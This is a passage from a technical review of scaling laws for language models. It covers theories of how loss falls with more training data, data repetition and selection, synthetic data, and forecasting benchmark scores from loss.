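
More training data lowers the loss faster when correlations fade slowly, because the horizon then grows quickly, and when distant context removes a lot of uncertainty. With γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, ten times the data makes the horizon 3.7 times as long and removes 35% of the excess loss.

The third step assumes that the model learns quickly within the horizon. If the loss from poor use of nearby tokens falls only as D^(−δ), then b is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). Cagnetta and colleagues expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks, kernel methods and models that count word sequences, because the number of possible contexts grows very quickly with context length. They tested it on a transformer by examining the loss for each context length up to 12 tokens, using only training sets at least ten times larger than the horizon argument requires for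 that length. Each loss approached its floor faster than D^(−0.185), as the theory requires.

The noise argument is based only on pairs of tokens, so it does not set a strict limit on what a network can learn. In artificial languages with hierarchical rules, transformers behaved as the theory predicts, but convolutional networks could do better.

### Two collections of text

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on the Wikipedia articles in WikiText-103.

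| | TinyStories | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| γ/(2β) | 0.325/(2 × 0.88) = 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.265/(2 × 0.94) = 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Data multiplier | about 42 | about 136 |
| Measured slope, first 5 sizes | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured slope, most sizes fitted | 0.149 to 0.175 (12 sizes) | 0.147 to 0.161 (8 sizes) |

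Most of the models had the GPT-2 design, with about 98 million parameters and one of two position encodings. The researchers also trained models of up to 600 million parameters on WikiText and models with the Llama design on TinyStories. They retuned the training settings at each dataset size and checked whether a larger model would help. They trained each model on its text several times, so D counts distinct tokens, as it did for Kaplan and colleagues. They measured the slope from the lowest loss at each D among models with different maximum context lengths.

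The agreement is good for a formula with no parameter fitted to the learning curve. It is less exact than the table suggests, because the predictions are given with one standard error and the measurements with 95% intervals. A 95% interval for the WikiText prediction would run from about 0.09 to 0.19, which corresponds to data multipliers from about 2,000 down to 40. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from β. On TinyStories, the measured slope also gets shallower as larger datasets are included in the fit. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this once the horizon approaches the maximum context length, but a loss nearing its floor would have the same effect.

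The floor matters because the fits appear to use total loss, although the theory concerns excess loss. The comparison can still be valid, because if the loss equals H_n at the horizon, its slope on log-log axes is the slope of H_n divided by 2β, whatever the floor. But the result is comparable with Kaplan's 0.095, which also describes total loss, and not with Chinchilla's 0.28 or 0.37. If half of the loss were irreducible, a slope of 0.141 would mean an excess-loss exponent b of about 0.28.

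### One curve for every context length

The theory also predicts how the learning curves for different context lengths are related. Predicting from n tokens of context becomes possible only after training on about n^(2β) tokens, and the loss then levels off at a height proportional to n^(−γ) if the floor H_∞ is negligible. With the TinyStories values, the curve for 16 tokens of context should look like the curve for 4 tokens, moved to 11.5 times as much data and lowered by 36%. Plotting n^γ times the loss against D/n^(2β) should therefore make all the curves coincide.

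For the GPT-2 models, the curves aligned on both collections. The match got visibly worse when Cagnetta and colleagues moved β outside its measured range. The match is stronger evidence than the slope alone, because many theories could produce one number near 0.185, but few would align a whole family of curves.

The Llama models trained on TinyStories are an exception. Their curves lined up best with β at about 0.65, for which the formula gives b = 0.25 and a data multiplier of 16, but the slope of their overall learning curve was compatible with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

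### How independent the prediction is

β can be measured just by counting, but γ requires trained models because there are far too many contexts of even ten tokens to estimate H_n from their frequencies. Cagnetta and colleagues used the loss of their best-trained models at each context length, which is an upper limit on H_n and approaches it as the training set grows. For TinyStories, they measured γ with the same GPT-2 models whose learning curve the formula is meant to predict.

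γ describes how loss changes with context at one dataset size, while b describes how it changes with the amount of data, so predicting b from γ is not circular. Other designs, including Mamba (a non-transformer network) and infini-gram (which predicts from counts of word sequences), also gave consistent values of γ on TinyStories. An earlier estimate of γ from compressed text, mostly news, was 0.23. Using that figure with WikiText's β would give b = 0.12 and a multiplier of about 290 instead of 136, so the choice of method and text can change the forecast substantially.

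The choice of fitting range also depended on the training runs. On WikiText, only the first three context lengths had clearly converged, so the estimate of γ uses only three points. The estimate of β uses six distances between 1 and 32 tokens, and the researchers chose this range because the horizon fell within it. A forecaster with only a small pilot would have to make these choices before seeing the larger runs. The formula is therefore most useful as a check on a fitted slope. On WikiText, the fitted slope was also more precise than the formula's prediction.

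### Beyond a few tens of tokens

Even with the largest training sets, the horizon reached only a few tens of tokens, which is short by the standards of current models. Correlations in WikiText fade in two stages, with the change at about 32 tokens. If the horizon is 30 tokens, ten times the data would extend it to about 100, where the fitted β no longer applies. The model's exponent would then change even if γ stayed the same.

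Large language models train on trillions of tokens and can have contexts longer than 100,000 tokens. If the WikiText formula held for 100,000 times as much data, a 30-token horizon would grow to about 14,000 tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues did not test near that scale, which they describe as the most pressing open question.

Text contains usable information at long distances. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) finds that in many texts, uncertainty about what comes next keeps falling as the context grows to at least about 10,000 characters. The horizon could therefore keep growing, but this does not show that γ stays constant. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) fitted a theory with power-law decay to measurements from several language models and collections of text. Most fits were excellent, but the Wikipedia curve bent more sharply than predicted. With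 Qwen and Llama models, the loss fell faster than a power law at first and was still falling at the longest contexts, where the predicted loss had nearly levelled off.

### Power laws without power-law text

A straight learning curve is not itself evidence for this theory. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Maissam Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers on sequences without power laws. They joined 8,192 points with about 53,000 random links (an Erdős–Rényi graph) and generated walks that moved to a random neighbour at each step. Each point was a token, and the model had to predict the next one. All tokens were about equally common, and correlations between them faded exponentially with distance in the sequence.

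The loss still followed a power law in D, with an exponent of 0.75 and a floor. An exponential curve had about 24 times the squared error. The exponent depended on the graph. It was 0.68 for a graph of 1,000 points and 1.36 for one with 50,000 points and 2 million links.

The simplest way to learn such a walk is to count how often each point follows every other point. Barkeshli and colleagues show that the excess loss from counting falls as 1/D, and for the 8,192-point graph their formula gives about 49,000/D nats. The transformers' exponent was 0.75, which is worse than the exponent of 1 from counting, so the way a network learns can affect b even when the data are very simple.

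These results fit into the horizon theory's more general formula. In a random walk, only the current point matters, so H_n stops falling at n = 1 and a longer horizon does not help. All the remaining loss comes from imperfect learning within the horizon, and b equals δ. However, the theory gives no way to calculate δ from the text. A forecaster has to know that δ is larger than γ/(2β) before using the formula, and the only direct evidence for this comes from the experiments on short contexts in TinyStories.

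### From word frequencies to a limit on returns

An older approach starts from Zipf's law, under which the frequency of the kth most common word is roughly proportional to k^(−a), with a near 1. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) derives a limit on b from this law through a chain of theorems, assuming a is above 1.

The prediction starts from Heaps' law, by which the number of different words in t tokens grows as t^(1/a), so new words appear at a rate proportional to t^(1/a − 1). To get from words to uncertainty, Dębowski uses an artificial text called a Santa Fe process, which has the same mathematics as Hutter's model of memorised cases. Each token pairs a fact, drawn with Zipf frequencies, with its fixed value, 0 or 1. Only new facts have unpredictable values, so the extra uncertainty is proportional to the chance that the next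 fact is new. This gives Hilberg's law with η = 1/a, and a data exponent of 1 − η.

For more general texts that obey Hilberg's law, Dębowski proves only that b is at most 1 − η. Roughly, a model trained on D tokens cannot predict a short new passage better than a perfect predictor that has just read the same D tokens. With η at 0.8, b could be at most 0.2, and halving the excess loss would take at least 32 times the data. Kaplan's 0.095 is within this limit, but both Chinchilla estimates exceed it. Dębowski notes that the estimates of η came from much smaller collections of text and doubts that such derivations can explain the whole spread of measured exponents.

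Since 1 − η is γ, Dębowski's limit is γ, and the horizon theory's value is γ/(2β). The limit is 0.325 for TinyStories and 0.265 for WikiText, but the measured slopes are only a little over half these limits. On these texts, taking β into account makes the forecast much more accurate. The theories would conflict if correlations faded more slowly than n^(−0.5), because γ/(2β) would then exceed the limit.

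Cagnetta and colleagues object that the Santa Fe construction is "highly stylized" and may not capture long-range dependencies in language. Word frequencies could still explain other parts of scaling. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) derives how loss falls with a model's width when each token depends only on the previous one and frequencies follow Zipf's law. The predicted curves closely match experiments on real text, but they describe the effect of model size, not the amount of training data.

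### What could separate the theories

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the training text affects the coefficient A but hardly affects the exponent b. Language models turn scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. When the correct prediction is nearly certain, the gradients that drive learning shrink as the model improves, and the loss falls as the cube root of training time. If the model reads each token once, training time is roughly proportional to D, so b is about 1/3 and the data multiplier is about 8.

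Fits that included a floor gave exponents between 0.31 and 0.37 for four Pythia models. Liu and Gore suggest that slopes of 0.14 to 0.19 describe early training, before predictions become sharp. The missing floor may also explain part of the gap between the two ranges, and different floors could make TinyStories and WikiText appear to have different exponents even if their true exponents are the same. But Liu and Gore's argument about early training does not apply directly to Cagnetta's models, which were trained on the same text many times.

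The theories' predictions differ most clearly for a text altered so that correlations fade faster with distance while γ and the word frequencies stay the same.

| Theory | What sets b | Effect of faster-fading correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction horizon (Cagnetta and colleagues) | γ and β | b falls |
| Word frequencies, in a Santa Fe process (Dębowski) | The Zipf exponent | None |
| Softmax (Liu and Gore) | How training sharpens predictions | b stays near 1/3, though A may change |

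An experiment by Barkeshli and colleagues comes fairly close to this test. They generated text from a table of how often each token follows another in real web pages, which roughly preserves word frequencies but removes every dependence beyond the previous token. Two-layer transformers had a data exponent of 0.55 on this text and 0.41 on the real pages. The training set-up was the same, and both fits included a floor. The lower exponent on real text is consistent with the horizon theory, since real text has distant context still to learn. But the exponents varied by 0.05 to 0.09 between model sizes, and switching between the two kinds of text altered γ as well as β.

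*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) instead splits the average loss into the losses on individual tokens. It attributes the smooth curve to different tokens being learned at different points as training steps, data or model size increase. Both the word-frequency and horizon theories would predict this, so it would be more informative to measure whether the tokens learned late are rare or depend on distant context.

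## Returns when data are repeated, selected or run short

A learning-curve formula assumes that every new example is a fresh draw from the same source. When fresh draws run out, developers can reuse old examples, keep only the most useful ones, or add data from other sources. A forecaster then has to estimate how many fresh examples the actual training set is equivalent to.

### A lower curve or a steeper one

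Suppose a new method needs only 1/s as much data as the old one to reach any given error. With n examples, it does as well as the old method would with sn, so its excess error is A(sn)^(−b). This is the old excess error multiplied by s^(−b), so the curve is lower but has the same exponent b.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates a 5.17-fold data saving for small language models. That would cut the excess error by 15% if b is 0.1 and by 39% if b is 0.3. The cut happens only once, and each further doubling of the data removes the same share of the excess error as before.

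A larger b helps more as the training set grows. If a method raised b from 0.1 to 0.15, starting from the same error, the training set would have to grow 27-fold for the method to match that 15% cut. After a millionfold increase, its excess error would be half the old method's. A comparison at one training set size cannot distinguish a saving from a larger b, so a forecaster needs results at several sizes.

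If Liu and Gore are right that the exponent b stays near 1/3, better training methods and better text for language models can lower the curve but not make it steeper.

### Training on the same text again

One pass over the training set is called an epoch. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, some for hundreds of epochs, to measure how quickly repeated text loses its value. They replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number of tokens:

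effective tokens = U + 15U(1 − e^(−(R − 1)/15))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of epochs, and 15 is a fitted constant. The first repeats count almost in full, but the value of each further epoch shrinks exponentially, so the effective number can never exceed 16U. With b = 0.3, the formula gives the following reductions in the part of the loss that more data can remove:

| Epochs | Fresh epochs they are worth | Reduction from repeating | Reduction from fresh text |
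|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 18% | 19% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 33% | 34% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 51% | 56% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 56% | 67% |
| No limit | 16 | 56% | 100% |

The top rows of the table agree well with experiment. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for one epoch on 178 billion distinct tokens. The bottom rows are less reliable because a model trained for too many epochs overfits, and its loss on new text rises. The formula cannot represent this rise, and Muennighoff and colleagues found that it greatly underestimated the loss of models trained for 44 epochs.

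Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, instead count every repeated token in full and add a separate charge for overfitting:

loss = E + A(UR)^(−b) + BN^(−β) + P(R − 1)N/U

The last term doubles when the model is twice as large or the text half as long. In a more flexible version with four fitted constants, each extra epoch adds a larger penalty than the one before.

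They tested each formula by training the model it predicted would have the lowest loss. With 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 arithmetic operations, this was a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven epochs under the older formula, and one with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three epochs under the flexible new formula. The larger model's loss was about 0.09 nats lower. This is better evidence than a close fit to existing runs, because a forecaster would use the formula to choose the model size and number of epochs.

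Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, avoided relying on a fitted formula. For each repeated run, they looked up how much fresh text would have given the same model the same loss. In the second epoch, a token was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one. The average value of all repeated tokens fell to half after about

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs

where D counts repeats. This is 5.5 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and about 11 at 300. At 5.5 epochs, the effective-token formula would put the average value at 86% instead of 50%, partly because Muennighoff and colleagues assign some of the cost of repetition to surplus parameters. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check ended with a higher loss than a single epoch on the same text.

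The best number of epochs also depends on whether the text grows with the model. On a fixed set of text, it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the amount of distinct text grew in proportion to the model, the best number hardly changed. A pilot with a small model on the full text would therefore overestimate the best number for the final model.

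The order of the repeats matters too. When Chai and Xiong trained on one portion of the text several times before moving to the next, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte, although each token appeared just as often. By comparison, their fitted formula implies that reading a text four times instead of using fresh text raises the loss by only about 0.01 bits per byte when there are five distinct tokens per parameter.

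Liu and Gore suggest that the number of training steps limits language models more than the amount of distinct text, and that reusing a large and varied dataset could therefore keep lowering the loss. The results for the second epoch fit this view, but the later rise in loss counts against it unless better training methods can prevent that rise.

### Spending compute in place of data

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. Their baseline, a single model with the best number of parameters and epochs, reached 3.75 nats. They then combined three changes.

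The first was much stronger weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero during training and so limits overfitting. The best setting was up to about 30 times the usual one. With it, larger models kept improving, and the loss approached 3.43 nats as the number of parameters grew. They also trained an ensemble of models from different random starts and averaged their scores for each possible next token, which reduces the errors that the models do not share. They estimated that the loss would fall to 3.17 nats if both the size and the number of models grew without limit. The baseline would need 5.17 times as much text to reach that loss.

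The 5.17 figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large models. For each model size, Kim and colleagues fitted a power law to the loss as the ensemble grew and took its floor, the estimated loss for an infinitely large ensemble. They then fitted a curve to those floors against model size and took that curve's floor. An actual ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models gave a 3.75-fold saving without any of this extrapolation.

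To see whether the saving would last, they repeated the procedure with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a learning curve to each method's four results. The exponents were all between 0.23 and 0.24, and the floors between 1.89 and 1.96 nats. If the true exponents and floors are equal, the methods differ only in A, and the saving is the same at every size.

The evidence for a lasting saving is weak because each curve has three constants fitted to only four points. If b is 0.235 and the floor is 1.9 nats, the 5.17-fold saving lowers the loss by about 0.6 nats at 200 million tokens, but by only 0.07 nats at 2 trillion. The fitted floors differ by that much, so the fits cannot show whether the saving would persist at the scale of a large language model.

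Ensembles take a lot of compute to run as well as to train. Kim and colleagues reduced the compute needed to run the model by training a single model with 300 million parameters on the real text plus text generated by an ensemble of eight such models. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) show in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* that extra compute has a limited predicted benefit when the training settings stay fixed. On 100 million distinct tokens, the formula of Lovelace and colleagues predicts that the best achievable loss stops falling at around 10^18 to 10^19 operations, because extra compute has to go into a larger model or more epochs, and both increase the overfitting term. This limit comes partly from the settings, since Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay tenfold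 cut the overfitting term by about 70%.

Baron and colleagues measured the best settings in small runs and fitted rules for changing them with scale. Doubling the number of epochs, for example, calls for about 58% more weight decay. They also added ensemble size to the loss formula. The earlier method's lowest loss, 3.35 nats, came at 10^19 operations. Their method reached 3.27 with the same compute and less than 3.20 with ten times as much. They chose these models by extrapolating from formulas fitted to runs that used at most a twelfth of the largest budget. With the new settings but no ensemble, the loss still began to rise at larger budgets.

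They estimate that training a second model becomes worthwhile at about 2 × 10^19 operations when the dataset has 100 million tokens. The same rule gives about 9 × 10^26 operations for a trillion tokens, although they fitted it to at most 400 million. Both figures are thousands of times the compute needed for one epoch at 20 tokens per parameter. Ensembles are therefore a way to use compute when data are very scarce, but are of little use to a project that has enough compute for only a few epochs.

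### Keeping the most informative examples

Selecting training examples can, in theory, change the shape of the scaling curve. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) analysed a perceptron (a simple linear classifier) trained on noiseless labels. With n randomly chosen examples, its error falls as 1/n. Each example adds less information than the last, because once the classifier has roughly learned the boundary between the classes, most new inputs lie far from it and are easy to label.

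Their method first trains a rough classifier, the probe, and ranks the available examples by their distance from its boundary. It keeps the closest ones, which are the hardest, and trains a new classifier on them. If the share kept is fixed, the error falls exponentially at first but then goes back to falling as 1/n. If the share shrinks as the pool of available examples grows, each example kept keeps adding about the same amount of information, so the error falls at least exponentially with the number kept.

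This n counts only the examples kept, and the pool they come from has to grow much faster. Selection therefore reduces training compute, but not the number of inputs that someone has to collect. It reduces the number of labels needed only if the examples can be ranked without labels. When the pool is small, keeping hard examples is worse than choosing at random, and it is better to keep the easy ones. Sorscher and colleagues found the same reversal in a neural network trained on CIFAR-10.

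The ranking also has to be very accurate. If the probe's boundary is 10 degrees away from the true one, keeping less than 24% of a large pool gives no further improvement. At 20 degrees the limit is 46%. Since a linear classifier's error is its angle divided by 180 degrees, these probes mislabel only about 6% and 11% of inputs. So even with a fairly good probe, error goes back to following a power law, and a forecaster who assumed exponential returns would be far too optimistic.

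Sorscher and colleagues compared eight existing measures of image difficulty on ImageNet, which needed labels. Most did poorly, and even with the best, only about 20% of the images could be discarded without raising the error. A new measure did about as well without labels, by grouping similar images and treating those far from the centre of any group as hard. Matching the full dataset with 80% of the images is equivalent to having 1.25 times as much data, which would cut excess error by 7% with the ImageNet exponent of 0.309. ImageNet may be an unusually hard test because its creators had already removed many uninformative images. Selection worked much better for a network already trained on other images, which needed only a tenth of CIFAR-10 to match the result from all of it.

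Later theory has further narrowed the conditions under which keeping only hard examples helps. In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) compared small and large pools of data, with either accurate or inaccurate labels. Keeping only hard examples gave the lowest error when the pool was large and its labels were accurate. In the other three cases, using all the examples was best.

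They use this to explain a conflict between published results on mathematical reasoning. On AIME, a mathematics competition, a language model trained on 1,000 carefully chosen examples scored 56.7%, compared with 53.3% for one trained on the full pool of 59,000. But on the hardest questions, scores rose from 28% with 1,000 examples to 65% with a million. They argue that the base model could already solve most ordinary problems but not the hardest ones. This is plausible, but the training sets differed in source as well as size, so these scores are weak evidence for it.

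*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) gives a case in which selection raises the exponent even when n counts the whole pool. For a ridge classifier on noiseless data, training on everything gives b = 1/2. Training on only the hardest examples, twice as many as there are input dimensions, gives b = 1. With 40 dimensions, that means 80 examples however large the pool is. Halving the error then takes a pool 2 times as large instead of 4. But 1/n is also the best possible rate with the full pool, so selection corrects a weakness of the squared loss without beating that limit. The result also assumes that examples are ranked perfectly by difficulty.

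### How strictly to filter web text

Developers of language models usually filter web pages for quality before training, and the best filter depends on how much compute they have. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compares models trained on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of a web collection. The 3% filter gave the highest accuracy with little compute, but looser filters overtook it as compute grew, even though no model saw the same text twice. Developers who chose a filter by testing small models would therefore pick one that is too strict for the final run.

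When text is scarce, training on unfiltered data can work best. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) made five filtered versions of a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually reached a lower loss when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so models trained on that version had to repeat the text far more often.

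Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl, training on unfiltered data would start to beat using one standard filter at about 10^30 operations. Their largest sample had 10 billion tokens, so the estimate extrapolates to a dataset 24,000 times larger and is little more than a guess at the order of magnitude.

### Adding other sources

Scarce text can be repeated more times when it is mixed with other text. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) ran over 2,000 experiments that combined a small specialised source, such as German text, with plentiful general text. Models could reuse the scarce source 15 to 20 times before their loss on it began to worsen, because the fresh general text limited overfitting. Their formula therefore applies Muennighoff and colleagues' discount for repetition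 only to the scarce source and counts the general text in full.

The added text can even be code. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing in Python could double the effective number of tokens for tasks in ordinary language.

When training text comes from several sources, the gain from more data depends on what the sources share and on the size of the model. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) extends the quantization model to this case, assuming that all sources need the same common skills but different rare ones. A model of fixed size has room for only some of the rare skills, so giving one source more weight can raise the loss on the others. In simulations, the paper's formula stayed accurate even when the sources shared up to 40% of the rare skills. A forecaster therefore can't add up the sources' separate learning curves, and has to run a pilot that varies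 the mixture.

### Generating more data

Synthetic data can make a small collection more useful, but the reported data savings depend on the comparison. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) used an existing language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to rewrite each document in a set of 200 million tokens. They mixed the rewrites with the originals and measured the loss on real web text. With 32 rewrites per document, the saving levelled off at 1.48-fold. It rose to 1.80-fold when they instead made each document into one long document by inserting generated explanations between its pieces.

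A 1.80-fold saving removes 13% of the excess loss if the exponent is about 0.235, as in the group's earlier experiments. Some of the gain may come from other data, because the model that wrote the new text was trained on far more than 200 million tokens. The group expects the method to work without that extra data, but has not tested this by training a generator on the same small collection.

For image classifiers, *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) reports larger savings from generating images that are difficult for the current classifier. To reach the same accuracy on real photographs, this method needed 7.5 times fewer images on a 100-class version of ImageNet, and 20 times fewer on the 1,000-class version, than generating the whole training set in advance. These factors compare two ways of making synthetic images, so they do not measure how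 many real photographs a synthetic image can replace.

### How much human text is left

The latest estimate of the supply, published by the research organisation Epoch AI in June 2024, is about 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, *Will we run out of data?*). If the trends of the time continued, developers would be using the whole stock at some point between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if they trained models on unusually many tokens per parameter. New text would do little to delay this. Kim and colleagues cite growth of about 3% a year for web text, compared with a fourfold yearly increase in training compute.

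The 300 trillion figure excludes low-quality text and already allows for training on the same text more than once. Multiplying it by a gain from repetition would therefore count that gain twice.

For a very large model trained on 14 trillion tokens, the full stock would be about 21 times as much data. Under the original Chinchilla fit, using all of it would remove 58% of the loss that more data can remove, and under the re-estimated fit 68%. These reductions would be only about 0.04 and 0.02 nats respectively, because little of that loss is left at 14 trillion tokens.

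## From predicted loss to benchmark scores

Developers usually measure a language model's abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed scoring method. If they forecast that training on more text will lower the model's loss by 0.04 nats, they still need a second forecast, from loss to benchmark score, to predict how many more questions it will answer correctly. Any error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted score.

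### The two-step method

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested this chain of forecasts on two open language models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. To predict their scores, the researchers trained a "ladder" of 16 small models on the same mix of text. They used four model sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and trained each size at four ratios, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. Together, the small models took less than 1% of the compute used for the two large ones.

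The first step fits the Chinchilla formula to the task loss, which is the negative log probability of the correct answer's text divided by its length in bytes. The second step converts the task loss L into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = g + (h − g) / (1 + e^(s(L − L₀)))

At high loss, accuracy is close to g, roughly the score from guessing, and at low loss it approaches a ceiling, h. L₀ is the loss at the midpoint, and s sets how steep the curve is there. Bhagia and colleagues fitted these four constants separately for each benchmark, using about 1,400 checkpoints (copies of the ladder models saved during and after training).

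An error in the predicted loss can have a large or small effect on the predicted accuracy, depending on where the true loss falls on the curve. Suppose that g is 25%, h is 100% and s is 10. If the true loss is at the midpoint and the forecast is 0.05 too low, the predicted accuracy will be about 9 points too high. If the true loss is 0.4 above the midpoint, where the model is still close to guessing, the same error raises the predicted accuracy by less than 1 point.

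The forecasts were fairly accurate given how far they extrapolated. Training the two large models took about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest run in the ladder. Across eight multiple-choice benchmarks, the average error was 3.8 percentage points for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger, and both forecasts were within 2 points on four of the eight. The table gives relative errors for the larger model on four benchmarks. MMLU consists of exam questions in 57 subjects, and the other three test science and everyday knowledge.

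| Benchmark | Error in predicted loss | Error in predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.9% | 7.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 18.5% | 4.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 9.4% | 17.5% |

The loss forecast for OpenBookQA was almost exact, but the conversion from loss to accuracy failed. A large error in the loss forecast for CommonsenseQA made the accuracy forecast only slightly worse.

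The forecasts tended to be worst on benchmarks where a small model's loss fluctuated most over its last ten checkpoints (a correlation of 0.82), a warning sign visible in the ladder itself. The ladder's design may also have made the first step less accurate. The large models were trained on about 570 and 380 tokens per parameter, well outside the ladder's range, and Kricheli and colleagues found that the ladder's four token-to-parameter ratios were too close together to separate the effects of data and model size reliably.

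*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) avoids fitting this S-curve in the second step because the result is sensitive to the starting values of the search and because constants fitted to one benchmark do not carry over to another.

### All-or-nothing scores

Some benchmarks give credit only for a completely correct answer. If an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

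| Accuracy per token | Loss per token (nats) | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% |

On a benchmark of 100 such questions, a model in the first row would score zero about nine times out of ten. A pilot with models from the first two rows would therefore show almost no difference in score, even though the loss falls by a quarter between them. If b is 0.3 and the floor is zero, ten times the data halves the loss. That adds 3 points to the score of a model that starts in the first row, but 22 points to the score of one that starts with a loss of 0.8. The effect is stronger for longer answers and for long tasks in which every step must succeed.

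Researchers call a capability emergent if it seems to appear suddenly in larger models. As Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) note in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, earlier work showed that the choice of score, or too few test questions, can create such jumps. In the example above, a score that gave credit for each token would rise smoothly. The jump still matters to a user who needs the whole answer, because nine correct tokens are of no use to them.

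### Wrong answers

A different problem with multiple-choice benchmarks is that the score depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the correct one, because the model chooses the answer with the highest probability. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four answers a probability of 0.4. It gets the question right if the other three have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has 0.5, although the loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases.

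Schaeffer and colleagues tracked individual questions from twelve benchmarks across five families of models. On ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the correct answer rose closely with training compute (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when they rescaled the probabilities of the available answers to add up to 1. Converting the probabilities into right-or-wrong scores weakened the relationship further.

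Larger models usually give more probability to the correct answer, but often to the wrong ones too, presumably because all the options are plausible text. For a given probability of the correct answer, the probabilities of the wrong answers can vary by orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this variation does not average out over many questions, because a shift in probability between two wrong answers matters only when one of them could be more probable than the correct answer. The average score may still change smoothly with scale, but the loss on correct answers alone does not determine it.

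### One average for many skills

Loss on general text is an even less direct guide, because it averages over everything in the text. If the quantization model is right, two models can reach the same loss with different sets of skills, so the conclusion depends on which text is used to measure the loss.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. Models with equal loss on C4 did equally well on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, whichever collection they were trained on. But when loss was measured on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, switching from C4 loss to code loss reversed which collection looked better. A likely explanation is that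 RedPajama contains more code, which lowers a model's loss on code without improving its English to the same degree.

Using separate losses on different kinds of text can help predict benchmark accuracy. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) takes this approach and reports that an accurate fit requires over 200 validation sets.

### How often a simple trend appears

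Lourie and colleagues also re-examined 46 tasks from a study by Samir Gadre and colleagues. Only 18 (39%) improved predictably, meaning that a straight line fitted well after a simple transformation of the loss or the score. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, was too noisy, showed no trend or improved suddenly.

The 39% figure does not measure how often the two-step method succeeds. Lourie and colleagues count sudden S-shaped improvements as unpredictable because they are hard to extrapolate, but the two-step method is designed to fit them. A forecaster who picks a benchmark and assumes a simple trend will still often be wrong.

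A trend found in one study may also fail to appear in another. Ten of the tasks were also part of a second project, where three behaved differently. CommonsenseQA followed a clean trend in one project and changed direction in the other, which used fewer answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second project, but that project's models covered only a narrow range of losses. The BoolQ result is a fault of the pilot rather than the benchmark, and a wider range of models would probably correct it.

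### Choosing between datasets

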